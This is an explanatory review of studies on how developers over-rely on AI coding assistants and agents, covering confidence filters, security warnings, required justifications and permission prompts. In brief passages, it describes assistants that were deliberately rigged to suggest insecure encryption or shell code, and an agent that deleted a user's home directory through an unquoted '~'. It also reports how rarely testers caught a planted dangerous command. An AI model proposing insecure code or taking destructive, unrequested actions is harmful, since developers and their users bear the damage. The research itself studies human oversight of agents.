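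A filter that predicted whether a suggestion was correct, rather than whether the developer would accept it, would do more to reduce the harm from overreliance. If it hid half of the 20 faulty suggestions in the first section's example and none of the sound ones, the developer would accept 8 faulty suggestions instead of 16. But the developer would be no better at spotting faults, and would still accept 90% of the sound suggestions and 80% of the remaining faulty ones.

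Hiding a suggestion also hides the assistant's limits. When no grey text appears, the developer can't tell whether the model's confidence was low, the connection was slow or too little had been typed to trigger a suggestion. They see only the suggestions that passed the filter, and may come to think the assistant is more reliable than it is. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut for showing a hidden suggestion. An editor could also display a small mark whenever it withholds a suggestion because of likely errors. The developer would then see at a glance that the next few lines may be harder than they look.

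## Security reminders and warnings while code is being written

Insecure code often passes ordinary tests. A website that stores passwords as plain text, for example, still lets the right people log in. To catch the fault, someone has to think of security unprompted or see a reminder on the screen.

A general reminder encourages secure code without identifying where the code may be unsafe. A specific warning concerns a particular line or choice, such as a weak hash function, and appears only when a check has found a problem. Only the warning is a limitation signal, but a reminder could still lead to safer code by changing what developers ask the assistant for.

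Concern about assistants and security goes back largely to an experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues with 47 students and professionals. Participants who used OpenAI's Codex wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Two other experiments, one with Codex and one with GitHub Copilot, found much less harm or even a benefit on harder problems.

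### Knowing about security without applying it

Most developers don't seem to raise security unless something prompts them to. In *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park et al., 2026), 61 undergraduates in a security class wrote two short Python programs with Bifröst, a classroom tool that connects the VS Code editor to a code model. The researchers had secretly trained the model to suggest insecure code, and the task descriptions didn't mention security.

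In the first task, students had to encrypt data, and the model suggested ECB mode, which leaves patterns visible because it encrypts identical blocks identically. In the second, they had to run Linux commands from Python, and the model suggested `shell=True`, which lets an attacker add commands if any of the command text comes from outside the program.

Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the insecure code in the first task and 60 did in the second. Yet 51 had completed security coursework, and 31 had said in a survey that they distrusted the security of AI-written code. Of those 31, 28 still submitted the insecure encryption.

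All three students who avoided ECB were in the distrustful group. Two had asked for a secure mode in their prompts, and the third replaced ECB with something better. Park and colleagues conclude that a critical attitude is a crucial first step, but three students are too few to support this, because all three would come from that group about one time in eight even if distrust made no difference.

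The failure rates don't measure how often students accept insecure code from an ordinary assistant, since the model was sabotaged. They also include students who would have written the same flaw unaided. Because every suggestion was meant to be faulty, the experiment couldn't measure how well students tell secure suggestions from insecure ones.

Afterwards, students received a report that identified the vulnerable lines and explained the danger. Among the 21 whose survey answers could be matched, the number who distrusted the security of AI-written code rose from 10 to 15. The students didn't do another programming task, and the increase in distrust is weak evidence that the report would change their code, because distrust had helped so little the first time.

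Professional engineers behaved similarly in *From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study by Bappy, Hossain and colleagues. The researchers interviewed 15 engineers about security and AI, then watched 14 of them program with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In the paper's main count, all 14 left security out of their first prompt, but another passage says only 12 did.

Only two engineers caught security problems that weren't mentioned in the task. One noticed that the agent's code for updating a user profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack he hadn't considered.

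Bappy and colleagues conclude that participants trusted routine and security-critical code to a similar degree, though this is an interpretation of how participants worked, not a measured comparison. In the interviews, most said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive work, and one was alarmed to realise that the agent could run scripts on his computer. The sessions suggest that these doubts rarely affected what participants typed or how closely they reviewed the result.

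The interview was also an accidental security reminder because it took place just before the programming. Few participants then addressed security, so the researchers think the reminder had little effect. But no comparison group skipped the interview, so we can't tell whether participants would have done even worse without it. Some may also have cared less because the code was only for research. One engineer said he was satisfied with his result but wouldn't have been in his job.

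### Forty-four developers who knew that security counted

Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. As a deliberate reminder, they told all of them that their code would be judged on security as well as correctness. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. They varied the order and which task came with Copilot, so 22 people did each task in each condition.

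Both tasks involved security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. In the connection task, developers had to write Java code that connected securely to a server. In the sign-in task, they had to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. This required OAuth, which gives a program access to someone's account without revealing the password.

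Two reviewers independently checked every solution that worked or needed only minor changes to work. They looked for known kinds of misuse and found nine.

| Result | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working solutions | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Outdated or unspecified encryption protocol | 18 | 19 |
| Accepted any server's certificate | 1 | 2 |
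| Didn't check the server's name | 22 | 22 |
| Sign-in task: working solutions | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions, both tasks | 0 | 0 |

Copilot helped people finish the tasks, especially the harder one, but made no significant difference to security. None of the connection solutions checked that a certificate belonged to the intended server. None of the sign-in solutions the reviewers assessed used PKCE, which stops another program from using an intercepted sign-in code.

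The count of fully secure solutions is a blunt measure, because one omission that everybody makes brings it to zero, however well they do on everything else. Almost nobody's code accepted arbitrary certificates, for example, because Java checks certificates by default and most developers kept that setting. The individual kinds of misuse are therefore more informative, though they also barely differed between the conditions.

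Many developers didn't realise that their code was insecure. After each task, they rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. They agreed in about 70% of the 88 ratings and disagreed in only 11. Copilot had no significant effect on these ratings either.

Developers also rarely passed the reminder on to the assistant. Seven used security-related words in their prompts, but five had copied those words from the task description. Of the other two, one asked Copilot to review finished code for security, received several recommendations and left without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted any certificate, with a note to fix this before real use, and Copilot corrected the problem only after he asked it to double-check.

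### Comparing people with and without a reminder

The study by Mousavi and colleagues can't show whether the reminder helped, because all 44 developers received it. The table's two columns show the effect of Copilot among people who knew security counted. Without the reminder, more of them might have switched off certificate checks, or the results might have been the same.

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing comparison, on a different task. The researchers hired 80 freelance developers in early 2024 to write the part of a Java website that registers new users and stores their passwords. They randomly divided the developers into four groups of 20. They gave the first group only the task, and also asked the second to use an AI tool, the third to store the password securely, and the fourth to do both. They did not forbid any group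 to use AI.

The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7. It earned points for hashing the password, for adding a long random salt, and for using a method that makes guessing slow. They treated 6 as the industry standard, which a developer could normally reach by using the bcrypt hash function with its default settings. These are the results for the first version each person submitted:

| Extra instruction | Average score | Sent back as plaintext | Scored at least 6 |
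|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Store password securely | 4.0 | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Of the 40 developers who received the security instruction, 19 reached the industry standard, compared with 4 of the 40 who didn't receive it. Both groups with the instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it. Asking developers to use AI as well didn't significantly weaken the instruction's effect.

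Developers misjudged whether they needed the instruction. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored the password securely anyway, but only six of the 40 who didn't receive it hashed the password in their first submission.

The instruction seems to have worked partly by changing how people used AI. In the group asked only to use AI, 14 AI users submitted working code, and two of them hashed the password. In the group given both instructions, all 13 AI users did. Most of them used the same tool, ChatGPT, so the difference probably came from what they asked it for or which parts of its answers they kept.

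Yardim and colleagues go further and claim that AI use improves security when developers also have a security instruction. The evidence is much weaker here, because people chose whether to follow the request to use AI. In the group with both instructions, six of the seven who didn't use AI submitted plaintext. People who ignored one instruction may have been more likely to ignore the other, although three of the six believed their code was secure.

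In an earlier part of the research, with 21 computer science students, some students received a secure suggestion but did not use it. One asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and adopted all of its suggestions except bcrypt. Two others, who had been asked to store passwords securely, received a recommendation for bcrypt but asked for a version without an external library. They got SHA-256, which is much easier to attack, and in one case the code had no salt.

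The freelancers' result is good evidence that asking developers for security makes a difference, but weaker evidence that a banner inside an assistant would. The instruction came from the people paying for the work and was part of the task. Developers may treat a client's request as a requirement and a tool's standing message as something they can ignore. The instruction was also more precise than a general call for security, since it was specifically about protecting the password.

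The type of task may explain why the freelancers did so much better than the 44 developers, who also knew that security mattered. Bcrypt is a well-known way to store passwords securely, and an assistant can supply it when asked. But someone has to know that steps like checking a server's name or adding PKCE exist. A reminder can prompt people to use what they already know or what their assistant can supply, but it doesn't tell them which steps they're missing.

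### Warnings about particular code

Yardim and colleagues also tested something closer to a specific warning. When a freelancer's first submission stored passwords as plaintext, the researchers asked for a revision that stored them securely. The request didn't identify a line or recommend a hash function, but it went only to people whose code had failed a check.

Of the 41 developers who received this message, 35 submitted a new version, and 19 reached the industry standard. The study had no comparison group of developers who submitted plaintext and received no message. Still, the developers had already handed in their work, so few would probably have revised it unprompted.

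The six who refused show the main weakness of such a vague message. Most of them thought the password was already protected, usually because the software had stored it in Base64. Base64 only rewrites data in a different set of characters, and anyone can reverse it. A message such as "Base64 isn't encryption, so use bcrypt" would have addressed the misunderstanding directly.

Before AI assistants, Peter Gorski and colleagues tested a warning that explained the problem in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018). They modified a Python encryption library to display a warning and advice when a program used it insecurely, and compared it with the unmodified library in an online experiment with 53 participants. Of those who received the advice, 73% fixed their insecure code.

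In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Felix Fischer and colleagues (2019) gave developers advice earlier, before they copied code from the question-and-answer site. Their system warned about insecure encryption examples and directed readers to safer ones that served the same purpose. The advice significantly helped people write secure code in a user study. Like HiLDe, whose users left fewer vulnerabilities in their code, the system combined a warning with a better alternative, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

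*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) reports the most direct test with an AI assistant. The researchers divided 76 freelancers into four conditions and gave them a password storage task. Three conditions included an imitation of ChatGPT set up to suggest MD5, an outdated hash function. The experiment examined security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions, and published guidelines on storing passwords.

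All three improved awareness, but 32% of the developers who were notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly thinking it was secure. Many were confident in their choice. Bappy and colleagues, who discuss the experiment as related work, write that security prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code.

The 32% doesn't show how well the warning worked, because MD5's weakness is widely known and some of the other 68% would have rejected it without a warning. The warning's effect is the difference in rejection rates between people who saw it and people who saw the same suggestion without it. The same caution applies to the 73% in the experiment by Gorski and colleagues.

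The assistant in this experiment always suggested MD5, so the results can't show whether a mistaken warning would make developers reject a good hash function just as often.

### When nothing recognises the flaw

The older experiments suggest that a warning works better when it appears while the developer is using the code and offers a safer replacement. There is no obvious reason this would change when an assistant writes the code. A warning could appear beside the assistant's suggestion, with a button to accept the safer version.

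The ability to detect the problem carries over less easily to ordinary assistants. An encryption library can detect a call to an insecure function regardless of who wrote it. In the experiment with the imitation ChatGPT, the researchers knew what to warn about because they had planted the flaw. An ordinary assistant has no list of its own mistakes, and if it suggests something insecure because it has learned an incomplete idea of what is secure, it may be unable to warn the user.

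After their study, Mousavi and colleagues went back to the saved chats of 38 participants and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". In the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases where the protocol was outdated or unspecified. It added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases, though it often mentioned the check in the others. In the sign-in task, it never mentioned the missing PKCE safeguard.

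Asking the assistant for a review is worthwhile, but a clean review is not good evidence that the code is secure. Every developer had also missed the flaws that Copilot missed. A warning system based only on the assistant's own review would have given no warning where people most needed help, and developers might have taken the lack of a warning as approval.

A separate checking program may not miss the same problems as the assistant, but it can miss others. Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard, a tool for finding misuse of encryption functions, but it didn't detect the relevant problems in the connection task. They knew of no automated tool that could find the problems in the sign-in task, so they relied on human reviewers.

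Detecting more familiar flaws is largely a solved problem. Park and colleagues used two existing checkers, Bandit and CodeQL, to find the insecure encryption and `shell=True` in the students' submissions. The same tools could have marked those lines while the students were still writing. But `shell=True` is dangerous only when an attacker can influence the command, so a rule that flags every use will also interrupt developers whose commands are fixed and harmless, and each false alarm gives them more reason to ignore later warnings.

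## Making developers explain or justify code before they accept it

A warning can only cover problems that some tool or person knows how to recognise. If an assistant instead asks "Is this change safe?" before the developer accepts a change, the developer might find a fault that no checker would detect.

None of the experiments below tested that question on its own, so they can't show directly whether asking it would change a developer's decision. People can also answer "yes" in good faith and be wrong, as the confident developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues illustrate.

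A yes-or-no question also takes only one click to answer, like the approvals that coding agents ask for. Researchers have mostly tested more demanding designs, which make people wait, decide for themselves first, explain code or write a reason. These studies are the closest available evidence, but their participants were mainly students or people doing tasks other than programming.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

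Cognitive forcing means making people reason for themselves before they can use an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In each round, it was wrong on three of the twelve scored questions because it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the main source of carbohydrates.

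The researchers tried three forcing designs. With "on demand", participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. With "update", they gave their own answer first and could then change it. With "wait", they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. None of these designs required participants to explain or justify a choice, although some later papers describe them as doing so.

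The table compares the forcing designs with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion immediately, and with a condition without AI. The figures are for finding the main source of carbohydrates.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

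Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It made no significant difference to performance across all the questions. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the overall figures imply that when it was right, the share of correct answers fell from about 72% to 67%. On this rough estimate, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions grew from 8 percentage points to 19. Forcing seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but it also led them to ignore some good advice.

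The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a plain delay may work about as well as making people commit to an answer. This matters for the later experiments because explaining and justifying also take time.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the ordinary ones. However, their wish to use the system frequently did not differ significantly, averaging 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary ones.

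The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with systems they liked and trusted more. That could be because forcing designs annoy people, or because trusting people follow an AI more closely whatever the design.

The benefits may also depend on the user. People who said they enjoyed mental effort improved significantly at giving the complete answer, including the best replacement, when the AI was wrong, but other people didn't. Forcing did help both groups find the main source of carbohydrates, raising their success rates from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

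### Learners who had to work for the code

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study involving code. The researchers developed seven techniques that make learners do some work before using what the AI has written. The participants were novice programmers from university courses, and the researchers wanted to help them learn, not to test whether they would reject faulty code.

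| Technique | What the learner has to do |
|---|---|
| Guided write-over | Type over the code line by line while reading explanations of it |
| Code puzzle | Put scrambled lines into the right order and position |
| Verify and review | Find and fix errors that the AI has added on purpose |
| Interactive pseudocode | Turn an outline of the solution into working code |
| Explain before usage | Answer the AI's questions about parts of the code |
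| Lead and reveal | Explain what each step should do before seeing the line for it |
| Trace and predict | Follow the code with a sample input and predict the values of variables |

In the first experiment, 82 students each used one of these techniques or a baseline that immediately gave them the code and an explanation. With only about ten students per version, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The researchers looked at how much friction each technique added and how well students then solved similar problems without AI. They judged that "lead and reveal" and "trace and predict" offered the best balance, requiring enough effort for students to learn without overwhelming them.

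Typing over the code and answering questions about it didn't make the shortlist. Typing could fall short because a person can copy a line accurately without considering whether it is right.

The researchers improved the two chosen techniques and had 42 students try both, along with the baseline. "Lead and reveal" gave students a more accurate sense of how well they could write similar code without AI than either alternative did, without increasing cognitive load. This is encouraging because many developers in the security studies were confident in insecure code. But a developer who knows they are weak at database queries may still accept a faulty one, because knowing your own ability is different from knowing whether a particular piece of code is correct.

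"Lead and reveal" would also be hard to use with a coding agent that changes hundreds of lines. It might suit a few lines where a mistake would be serious, such as a permission check. "Verify and review" is most like deciding whether to accept code, but a workplace version would be risky because any planted error the developer missed could end up in the product.

*Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) studied a lighter intervention in an introductory Python course in an online data science master's program. Students could ask for AI-generated hints on their programming assignments. In the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned students to write a short reflection before each hint, after it, or not at all. In the second, every student got a reflection prompt, which was either open-ended or gave specific guidance on what to write about.

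Students wrote better reflections when the prompt came before the hint, asked about planning or gave specific guidance, but in each case they were less satisfied with the hints. Their immediate performance didn't differ, so the trade-off in the paper's title is between satisfaction and the quality of the reflections. The trials don't show that better reflections led to better code. Final marks could hardly have shown a benefit, because students could resubmit their work and almost all of them got full marks on most of it.

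The ratings still matter to anyone building such a tool, because a company that chose prompts by user satisfaction would tend to drop the ones that made students think hardest.

Everyone in these two studies was learning to program or taking a programming course. Professionals usually know more, which should help them answer questions about code. But unlike students, who take a course to learn, a developer with a deadline may treat the same question as an obstacle.

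### Writing a reason for each decision

The best evidence that asking for a reason can help people tell good suggestions from bad ones comes from academic writing. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which students in a university data science course wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving their proposal.

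The researchers instructed the model to make four of the suggestions sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or proposed an unsuitable structure. All the students saw a note that AI can make mistakes.

The main comparison involved 129 students. All had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, but only half had to write a brief reason each time.

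| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Gap between the rates | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and slightly more sound ones. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could easily be chance, but the improvement in telling flawed suggestions from sound ones was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

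Requiring a separate click for each suggestion seems to have had almost no effect by itself. In a third group, 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did so, nearly the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one by one.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the request for a reason caused the difference. They acknowledge that writing reasons also takes time, and that being asked for one may lead students to suspect that some suggestions are bad. General suspicion would probably have made students reject more sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. Extra time is harder to rule out, especially since a 30-second wait did about as well as the other designs in the meal experiment. The researchers suggest adding a group that writes something equally long but doesn't evaluate the suggestions.

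Many of the reasons students gave were superficial. They most often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with vague approval, such as "worth adding". Some repeated the same few words for several suggestions. Others relied on a general rule, for instance that more evidence is always good, without checking whether the evidence existed.

Some students also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Of those who turned down the invented theory, 14 mentioned a factual problem, while another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument. The same reasoning could lead them to reject a real theory that challenged their view. A developer might reject an insecure function because they dislike its name, without learning that it is insecure.

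Students who didn't accept everything took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion when they had to give reasons. If the acceptance rates and extra time were the same for the first section's 100 code suggestions, of which 20 were faulty, the developer would accept about 8 faulty suggestions instead of 13. This would take an extra 37 minutes, or nearly eight minutes for each fault stopped. If only 5 of the 100 suggestions were faulty, it would take about half an hour to stop each fault.

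Results may also differ for code. Developers can often run a change or look up a function, so asking them for a reason might prompt a useful test. But each writing suggestion contained a single proposal in plain language, while a diff may contain forty sound edits and one bad one. "Adds the login page we agreed on" is a sensible reason to accept the whole diff, but writing it would not reveal the bad edit. A developer could also ask the assistant to write the reason.

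The students did this once, in an ungraded class activity where half the suggestions were flawed. The experiment can't show whether people would still write thoughtful reasons after weeks of mostly sound suggestions.

### When an extra step made no clear difference

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from 34 employees of a large company. Each participant answered eight questions about topics such as leave and travel rules. They had a reference document and an AI-generated answer, which they could use, edit or ignore. Four of the AI's answers were false.

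The researchers tested three extra steps. One group had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, another had to read the document first, and a third saw coloured marks on passages similar to the AI's answer. Each group had its extra step for only half the tasks.

Answers scored an average of 5.77 on a six-item quality checklist when the AI was right and 4.34 when it was wrong. None of the steps significantly reduced this difference. But participants used the AI's text in only 13% of the tasks where it was false, compared with 92% where it was accurate, so there was little overreliance left to prevent. The AI's false answers were also always on the same four questions, which may have been harder. Only about 11 people used each step, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

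The paper warns that people may rely on AI more when a demanding step is absent. On tasks without an extra step, people who sometimes had to write their own answer on other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), and it compares different people rather than the same people before and after losing the step. The possibility still deserves testing, because requiring developers to give reasons only for risky changes might make them less careful with the rest.

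Some participants mixed true and false information. In a task about hotels for personal travel, one kept the AI's false statement that staff could use the company credit card, then added the correct instruction to use their own. Developers could do something similar by adding a correct check to a function while leaving the assistant's faulty one in place.

Writing their own answer first didn't always keep people from accepting the AI's errors either. One participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's false answer and submitted a reworded version of it.

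### Choosing the question

Coding agents often present a plan before they start work, so developers can catch a mistake before it spreads through the code. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared questions about AI-generated plans in an experiment with 214 people. The five tasks involved writing, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Each came with a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step.

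One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether that feedback identified the error.

People who considered assumptions overlooked significantly fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed", and answering both questions was no better than answering one. This suggests that some questions work better than others, but does not show that either question works better than none.

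Another analysis in the paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed two of the unadjusted results. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy before adjustment, but after adjustment it had significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no question. Feedback also became more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate answers as accurate, but the paper doesn't explain them.

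The wording of the questions may matter as much as the type of thinking they require. GPT-4o had written possible answers about each step for the assumptions question, while the what-if question used a fixed template. The group that got the assumptions question therefore received extra information about the plan, and may have benefited from a limitation signal as well as an uncertainty prompt.

Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, even though those who answered it overlooked the most errors. This is better evidence than the meal experiment that people's opinions can be a poor guide to which forcing design works.

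### Knowledge and effort

A question can help only when the developer knows enough to answer it. Many students who rejected the invented theory never noticed that it was invented. Those who did notice had checked the source, drawn on what they already knew, or been sceptical enough to want to check. General security reminders have the same limit.

More specific questions can supply some of that knowledge. A developer asked "Where does this code check the server's name?" has a better idea of what to look for than one asked "Is this change safe?" But the tool's designer must have anticipated the need for that check, or the assistant must have identified it, so the tool can't ask about flaws that both have missed. Tao and colleagues point out that asking for reasons may mostly help people who already know the subject, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

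The developer also has to make an effort, and software can't easily tell a considered answer from a quick one. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes a writing chatbot that required requests of at least 20 words. People could meet the minimum by repeating themselves, so the researchers added a check for repeated sentences. A minimum length for code justifications would encourage similar padding.

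One experiment compared six ways of making a chatbot harder to use, with 24 participants doing short writing tasks. One version made users draft their own response first, and another made them hold down four keys to read the chatbot's reply. All six increased workload and the time people took, and made people feel that the writing was more their own, but their effects on memory were less consistent. The extra effort was useful when it went into the task, and got in the way when it went into satisfying the rule or managing the interface. With code, developers put effort into the task when they trace what happens to an empty input, and into satisfying the rule when they reword "looks fine" for another required explanation.

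Asking developers for explanations less often could make the effort easier to sustain. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest using them when the AI's confidence isn't high. Relying on confidence alone to trigger them would be risky, as with Devin's ratings. A team could also require written reasons for any change to passwords, payments or permissions, regardless of the assistant's confidence level.

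## Permission prompts in coding agents

Unlike required explanations, permission prompts are already part of everyday programming. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works. A single task, such as reorganising a login system, can produce dozens of prompts, which places a heavy burden on the user.

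Permission prompts are also harder to judge than diffs, because some of a command's effects never appear in the finished code. If an agent sends a password file to an outside server, the code it was writing may show no sign of it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the most direct test of whether people catch a dangerous request. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

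Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. The margin of sampling error for the refusal rate is about two percentage points either way.

Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they saw it after 50 or more prompts.

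To judge how well the testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones, we also need to know how often they refused harmless ones, which Anthropic doesn't report. In normal use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they refused the dangerous command about 11 percentage points more often than an ordinary one, and only about 2 points more often late in a session. The 3% figure comes from different people doing different work, but the comparison suggests that by the fiftieth prompt, the content of a request hardly affected whether testers approved it.

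The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are. They weren't working on their own projects, so they wouldn't have lost anything if a folder was wiped, and they may have wanted to finish the session and get paid. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. The command was also meant to be obviously dangerous, which real mistakes often aren't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. On many systems, an unquoted `~` means the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead.

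Anthropic also had a reason to want prompts to look weak, because it published the result while making an automated check, rather than the developer, the default reviewer of most actions in Claude Code. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain how the research company chose when to show one. The 13.6% figure may still be right, but an independent replication would be useful before anyone treats it as a general catch rate.

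The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate. It is consistent with habituation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest or had tasks that produced many routine commands. They were probably also more tired. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers could have everyone answer at least 60 prompts and choose at random whether the dangerous command comes fifth or fifty-fifth.

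### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts reflexively but scrutinise plans more. Several other explanations are possible, and they have different implications for design.

Habituation is plausible because permission prompts appear much more often than plans. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. But about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session also approved it, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason people missed it. They may already have had the habit of approving prompts when they started.

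Dangerous commands are also rare, so even an attentive developer would approve nearly every command. That makes the 97% very weak evidence of carelessness. The experiment is much better evidence, because the correct response there was to refuse. Rarity could still have made people less careful, since they tend to stop looking for things they rarely find. The experiment's prompts were both repetitive and almost always harmless, so we can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by keeping the number of prompts the same and varying how many are dangerous.

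Plans may also be easier to understand than commands because they describe the work in ordinary language, while developers have to work out a command's consequences themselves. This probably matters for commands like `python migrate.py`. But it doesn't explain well why most testers approved a command that was meant to be clearly dangerous, unless the danger was much clearer to the researchers than to the testers.

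Finally, plans may need more correction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working, in a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows most of the common problems at once, and a developer who rejects it may just be asking for a correction, such as using an existing table.

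This last explanation could account for most of the gap between 97% and 39% even if people read both equally carefully. The 39% therefore doesn't show that developers would catch a dangerous step in a plan. Nobody knows how many rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users approved. A fair comparison would put equally serious faults into plans and prompts at the same rate.

### How many prompts it takes to stop one danger

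Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a rate invented for illustration. If developers catch only 13.6% of dangerous requests, they answer about 7,350 prompts (1,000 / 0.136) for each one they stop.

| Share of dangerous requests refused | Prompts answered per danger stopped | Dangers approved per danger stopped | Time, at 5 seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5,900 | 4.9 | 8 hours |
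| 13.6% | 7,350 | 6.4 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 20,000 | 19 | 28 hours |

Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would stop one dangerous action every 74 working days at the middle rate, and one every 200 at the lowest. At five seconds per prompt, the middle rate means about ten hours of clicking for each dangerous action stopped, which is worthwhile if it saves a customer database but not if it saves a temporary folder. The estimate also leaves out the time lost to each interruption, which is probably longer than the five seconds spent answering the prompt.

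The share of requests that are dangerous is unknown and must vary between projects. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to classify nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public API. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though not necessarily dangerous, since they include actions such as emailing a customer, which the user may well have wanted.

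Asking less often could help a great deal if the tool chose the right requests. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests were dangerous, and the tool asked about only 2,000, including 90 of the dangerous ones. At the same 13.6% catch rate, developers would stop about 12 dangerous requests, compared with about 14 if they answered all 100,000 prompts, but they would answer only about 160 prompts for each one stopped. If the shorter list made them even slightly more attentive, raising the catch rate above 15%, they would stop more dangerous requests than by answering every prompt. However, the other 10 dangerous requests would go ahead without a prompt.

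### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

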